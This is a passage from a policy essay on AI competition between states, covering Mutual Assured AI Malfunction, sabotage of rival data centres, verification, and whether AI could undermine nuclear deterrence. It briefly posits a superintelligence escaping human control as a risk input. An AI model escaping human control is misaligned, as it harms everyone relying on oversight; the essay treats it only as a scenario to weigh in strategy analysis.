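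Fear of losing control of AI can also help the follower. Suppose both governments see a one in five chance that a superintelligence would escape human control, and each thinks an escape would be as bad for it as a war. Winning is then worth only 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 90, or 14, to the leader, and the leader's critical risk falls from 0.31 to 0.13. Conceding becomes worse for the follower, because it leaves the leader free to build a superintelligence that might escape, so the follower's critical risk rises from 0.20 to 0.36.

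This works only if nobody builds a superintelligence once the leader has conceded. If the follower plans to build one itself, both governments face the same danger whoever wins, and their critical risks go back to 0.31 and 0.20.

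## Whether a state behind in AI could turn higher stakes into leverage

A government with a high critical risk will accept a lot of danger, but this gives it leverage only if it can create danger or hurt its rival in some other way. In 1996 China could create danger by firing missiles into the sea. A government that is behind in AI would need a way to make the leading state slow down, and the best-known proposal is sabotage.

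### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power will let a rival build a superintelligence, whether it fears the rival's success or an accident. They therefore expect governments to disable any project that seems to be getting close. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

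The clearest trigger is fully automated AI research, which the paper calls an "intelligence recursion". Hendrycks has described thousands of AIs doing such research as a red line at which other states would act. Those states could begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with sabotage gives the other government a chance to back down before the attacks become physical.

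Restraint is supposed to follow because a government that expects to lose its project before finishing it has little reason to spend billions on it. It might instead accept limits and inspections, provided its rivals did the same. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell each other which projects they would attack, and to build data centres in remote places where an attack would kill fewer people. Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say they hope this will prevent a dangerous race for some years, until governments can agree on something more stable.

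A government does not need good AI of its own to sabotage someone else's. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to try sabotage, because Russia cannot otherwise compete.

### Why sabotage takes resolve

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, does not depend on retaliation, because the saboteur stops the project directly, much as the United States has tried to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But the leading state can retaliate against the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that in 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on an American data centre would be even more dangerous. China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. The threat of sabotage therefore works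 only if the trailing state would accept retaliation and the leading state believes this.

We can add this to the formula for critical risk. Let s be the probability that sabotage makes the leader stop, and r the probability that the leader's retaliation grows into a disastrous war. If there is no war but the sabotage fails, the follower is where it would have been if it had conceded, which we again score as 0. It should go ahead if

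(1 − r)sW + rD ≥ 0,

which gives

r ≤ sW/(sW − D).

The table uses the follower's numbers from the earlier examples, before and after its leaders come to believe that conceding would end their rule.

| Chance that sabotage works | Risk of war accepted with ordinary stakes (W = 40, D = −160) | Risk of war accepted with survival at stake (W = 100, D = −100) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.33 |
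| 25% | 0.06 | 0.20 |

Higher stakes always make a government willing to accept more risk, but so does a better chance of success. A government that fears for its survival and has a one in four chance of success will accept no more risk than one with ordinary stakes that is sure to succeed. Doubts about whether sabotage works therefore weaken the resolve of the state behind in AI as well as its capability.

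Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China will come to expect disempowerment. If it does, he sees a 60 percent chance that it will take action that delays American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three will happen. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, and raising each by ten points would increase the result to 39 percent, while lowering each by ten points would reduce it to 15 percent.

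His main reason for expecting Washington to back down is that Americans care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. But giving in to an attack might look weak, and politicians who wanted a confrontation could win the argument. A president could partly avoid this by saying he was slowing down because of his own worries about safety.

### Five conditions

China's experience in the 1990s suggests five conditions that would help a weaker government turn higher stakes into concessions. China met them fairly well, but a state that is behind in AI would have more trouble meeting them.

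| Condition | China and Taiwan, 1995–98 | A state behind in AI |
|---|---|---|
| The weaker side has a usable means of pressure | Held | Holds in part, since sabotage may only cause delay |
| The stronger side knows the weaker side's stakes | Mostly held | Fails for now |
| The demand is limited | Held for visas and public statements | Unknown |
| The weaker side can see whether the stronger one complies | Held | Fails for now, though inspections might help |
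| The stronger side's lead does not remove the pressure during bargaining | Held | Unknown, and depends on how fast AI advances |

Even with all five largely in its favour, China won only modest concessions, and Washington may have made some of them for other reasons.

### A usable means of pressure

China's missiles were convenient because it could fire a few, stop, and fire more later without hurting anyone. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably a cyberattack that interrupts a project. Governments already hack each other, so this would be less shocking than a missile. Hendrycks and Khoja think the biggest AI projects are easy targets. Their data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that companies cannot easily put them underground, and security at most AI companies is lax. Fixing this would take time and money that the leader would rather spend on research.

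Mazarr is more skeptical, repeating an argument he made with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. That is a strong objection to any plan to destroy a rival's whole AI industry, though delaying one project would require hitting far fewer targets. Delaney notes that Americans might be unable to tell whether a long-range Chinese missile was carrying a nuclear warhead. China would therefore risk a nuclear reply even to a conventional attack, which makes a missile strike on the United States barely usable as a means of pressure.

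Sabotage might also achieve too little. In *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), David Abecassis argues that it would usually cause only delay, because developers can restart from the last good version of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, which he admits are a small sample, the United States and China often sabotage each other in secret and both carry on more slowly.

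But a delay could greatly help a government that is close behind. Chinese models trail American ones by seven or eight months, by a reasonable estimate, so the six-month delay in Delaney's definition would close most of the gap unless the United States also delayed China. A country several years behind would gain much less.

Rehman and his colleagues also objected that a government told to stop or face sabotage loses its project either way, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even if the government refuses to stop, threats can steer it away from the most dangerous kinds of research or make it spend money on protection. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a race, but it is less helpful to a follower that needs the leader to accept a lasting limit.

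The same essay says that it does not matter whether anyone can tell who carried out the sabotage. This is true if the saboteur only wants to break something, and staying anonymous may help it escape retaliation. But a government that wants a concession has to let its opponent know who is attacking and what would make the attacks stop. In 1996 everyone knew that the missiles landing near Taiwan were China's.

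### Chips, minerals and Taiwan

Economic pressure is easier to attach to a demand, because a government can announce it and later lift it. Delaney mentions sanctions and export controls as ways of pressing a rival without attacking its AI projects. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and restricted exports of some of them in 2025 during its trade dispute with the United States. Such restrictions carry much less risk of war than sabotage. But they hurt car makers and arms manufacturers as well as AI companies, and they lose force as buyers find other suppliers.

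Chips offer more direct leverage over AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think the supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Many of the most important factories are in Taiwan, and Hendrycks and colleagues treat American dependence on them as a weakness. China could threaten that supply by threatening the island, which would link the dispute over AI to the much older one over Taiwan.

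Putting pressure on Taiwan would be a dangerous way to bargain. It would raise American stakes, as the missiles of 1996 did, but this time the American economy would be at risk as well as the alliances. It would not affect the chips already in American data centres, so it would come too late if the United States could begin an intelligence recursion with them. Delaney also thinks that attacks on data centres in the United States would seem less outlandish if fighting broke out over Taiwan. Pressure on Taiwan might therefore lead to the kind of attack that China had hoped to avoid.

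### Whether the leader knows the follower's stakes

By 1995 Beijing had been threatening to use force over Taiwan's independence for some 45 years. Americans argued about how far Beijing would go but knew it cared. Beijing has given no comparable public warning about American AI. Washington might not believe such a warning, since, as Delaney points out, China has issued many "final warnings" without following through.

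The threat would also sound strange because, as Wildeford and Delaney observe, governments regard training an AI model as normal and legitimate, and a missile attack on a data centre as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such attitudes change, and that mutual assured destruction would have seemed absurd in 1930. They add that security officials in both countries already understand what a superintelligence could do, and that these officials routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it.

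That is probably right about the analysts. Political leaders are less certain to judge correctly what the other side would risk, and China's leaders misjudged this in 1996.

A state behind in AI could show its resolve more clearly by starting with small attacks and gradually escalating. Hendrycks and Khoja see early escalation as a last resort for communicating what a state won't tolerate. But a bluffing government could start the same way, so the leading state might learn little until the attacks became dangerous.

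Each government might also see itself as the defender. Rehman and his colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this mistakes self-defence for aggression, since the country seeking total dominance is the aggressor. Whoever is right, Americans whose data centres had just been attacked would probably see the attack as aggression and become more determined to resist.

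### Whether the demand is limited

Washington could tighten its visa rules in 1997 without giving up anything it badly wanted. But a follower that asked the leader to stop fully automated AI research would be asking it to give up the part of AI it may value most, even though the leader could still improve and sell AI by other means. The heads of leading American AI companies have described this kind of research as a way to speed up progress enormously. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

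Wildeford and Delaney think Washington might refuse in order to keep the chance of using AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. A joint slowdown would be easier to accept. Delaney expects a Chinese government frightened enough to attack American projects would probably also limit its own. If China attacked while still racing ahead, he thinks the United States would probably escalate.

The follower would also have to say what it objected to. AI companies automate their research gradually, and the leader could keep each step so small that none seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice if the American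 power grid went down, while even a company's own staff might disagree about when its research became fully automated.

Private companies make limited demands harder to meet. Clinton's administration could decide for itself what a Taiwanese vice-president was allowed to do in Los Angeles, but a president who wanted to make a concession on AI would have to stop research at several companies that had invested heavily in it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models. Delaney expects the government to take a more active role if China attacked these laboratories. Abecassis suggests in his MIRI essay that a government might instead leave them alone, for fear that any interference would spoil its chance of winning.

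Sabotage, by contrast, affects a company directly. The company's directors might drop a project they expected to lose, even if the president wanted it to continue. They might equally ask the government for protection, which would turn the company's problem into a confrontation between two states.

### Whether the follower can see compliance

When Lien Chan's visit to Los Angeles ended early, China could see that Washington was enforcing its new rules, and Clinton made his statement about Taiwan publicly in Shanghai. Research inside an AI company is much harder to observe. Foreign intelligence services can count chips and photograph data centres, but they can't photograph a better algorithm, which may matter as much. Arnold's example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American officials and developers in January 2025 because the company had built it with far less money and equipment than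 its American rivals used.

Either overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be dangerous. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile advanced chips, then sabotaging what turns out to be an ordinary cloud computing programme. Or American spies might miss a new design until it is too late. Each government would also have reason to understate its progress to avoid sabotage, so a real slowdown might be hard to tell from a fake one.

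Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist even if no one had thought of MAIM. That is a reason not to blame their proposal for the dangers, but it does not help a follower check whether the leader has kept a promise. They also say that in most forecasts an intelligence recursion takes months to years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave time to notice it. Abecassis thinks it might take only days or weeks.

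Inspections would help most. Governments could check where chips are and use AI systems to inspect data centres without revealing everything inside. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade governments to allow this. In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis objects that the argument is circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish research it cannot see, yet it is supposed to use that threat to obtain inspections. It could threaten something else, such as the leading state's wider economy, but the leading state would have strong reason to resist such blackmail.

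He would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Inspectors could check this far more easily, but the leader might be less willing to accept it, because it would have to give up many useful kinds of AI along with the dangerous ones. Beijing did not face this problem over visas, because Washington would give up little by refusing them and Beijing could easily monitor whether it had.

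China does have one advantage. Arnold thinks American laboratories are easier to spy on than Chinese ones, so Beijing might be able to see whether Washington was complying. Washington would have more trouble checking on Beijing, though, which could rule out a joint slowdown. Spies who get inside a laboratory can also steal its models. A commenter defending *Superintelligence Strategy* in response to Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that theft is itself a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap.

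### Whether the lead removes the leverage

The United States gained no ability to stop Chinese missiles during the nine months of the 1995–96 crisis, so Beijing could wait for a better moment and still have the same means of pressure. A state that is behind in AI may not be able to wait. Mazarr and his colleagues argue that a country that reached superintelligence before being attacked could then prevent the attack, giving it a veto over its rival's strategy. The follower would have to act while still unsure how close the leader was to superintelligence. They warn that this could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

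The leader could also protect itself by ordinary means. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry resilient enough to discourage conflict and keep American progress going. Mazarr's similar proposal includes spreading out AI facilities and pairing their protection with promises not to attack China's. If this worked, nobody would gain much by striking first, but the follower would lose its leverage and have to rely on American promises. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want governments to avoid hardening their projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

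If China fell behind in AI, it would still have its nuclear weapons. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment applied Jervis's argument about resolve to AI. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, he said, but the United States cannot push Russia very far on things Russia cares about. An AI leader would face the same limit, as long as its rival could retaliate after a nuclear attack.

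He and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, consider three ways AI might remove that ability. It might help a country find and destroy all of an enemy's weapons at once, disable the communications needed to launch them, or intercept the missiles in flight. They doubt that AI will soon achieve any of these reliably. Seawater blocks radar, and a navy would have to find every enemy submarine at the same moment. China generally keeps its submarines near its own coast, where it can protect them more easily, and carries some of its missiles on trucks. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the interview, lists decoys, tunnels, night movement and attacks on satellites among the ways to hide these mobile missiles.

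The leading state would also have to trust its own AI. Lalwani asked whether a president would believe a system that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. If the president had any doubt, China would keep much of its leverage. But she and Winter-Levy accept that very fast AI progress could change their conclusion, because it would leave other countries no time to respond.

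Pimpale (2026) argues the opposite in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He thinks a disarming attack has always been possible but too expensive, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of designing and making military hardware to a tenth. The state ahead in AI could then afford large fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones to find submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space to stop any surviving missiles.

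His argument depends on what it costs to stop one more missile. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the defender loses the arms race. The defender would win if interceptors cost only $100,000, but that would take a hundredfold drop in price. He forecasts a tenfold drop, to $1 million, which would only make the two sides' costs equal.

Even a tenfold fall in costs looks optimistic on Pimpale's evidence. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, research and administration make up roughly half to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. For costs to fall tenfold, AI would also have to make parts and production much cheaper. Pimpale expects some savings there, because much of the price of a satellite component covers testing and design, but he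 does not show that they would be large enough.

For the next ten years or so, Winter-Levy and Lalwani's view is more convincing. The attacker would need several new systems to work together almost perfectly while its rival tried to defeat each of them. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. That forecast would be less reliable if AI greatly accelerated science. An OpenAI paper on international security considers a century of military science taking place every decade, and warns that governments have never prepared for anything like it. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises the possibility of a "wonder weapon" that could disable an enemy's command systems. Nobody can rule this out, and a government whose survival depended on its missiles would act before it had proof.

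Pimpale expects the fear of losing a nuclear deterrent to change policy long before anyone could carry out a disarming attack. A state behind in AI might build more missiles, or prepare to launch them as soon as its sensors detected an attack. This would make its weapons harder to destroy and give it another way to raise the shared risk of war. But launching that early would leave its leaders only minutes to recognise a false alarm.
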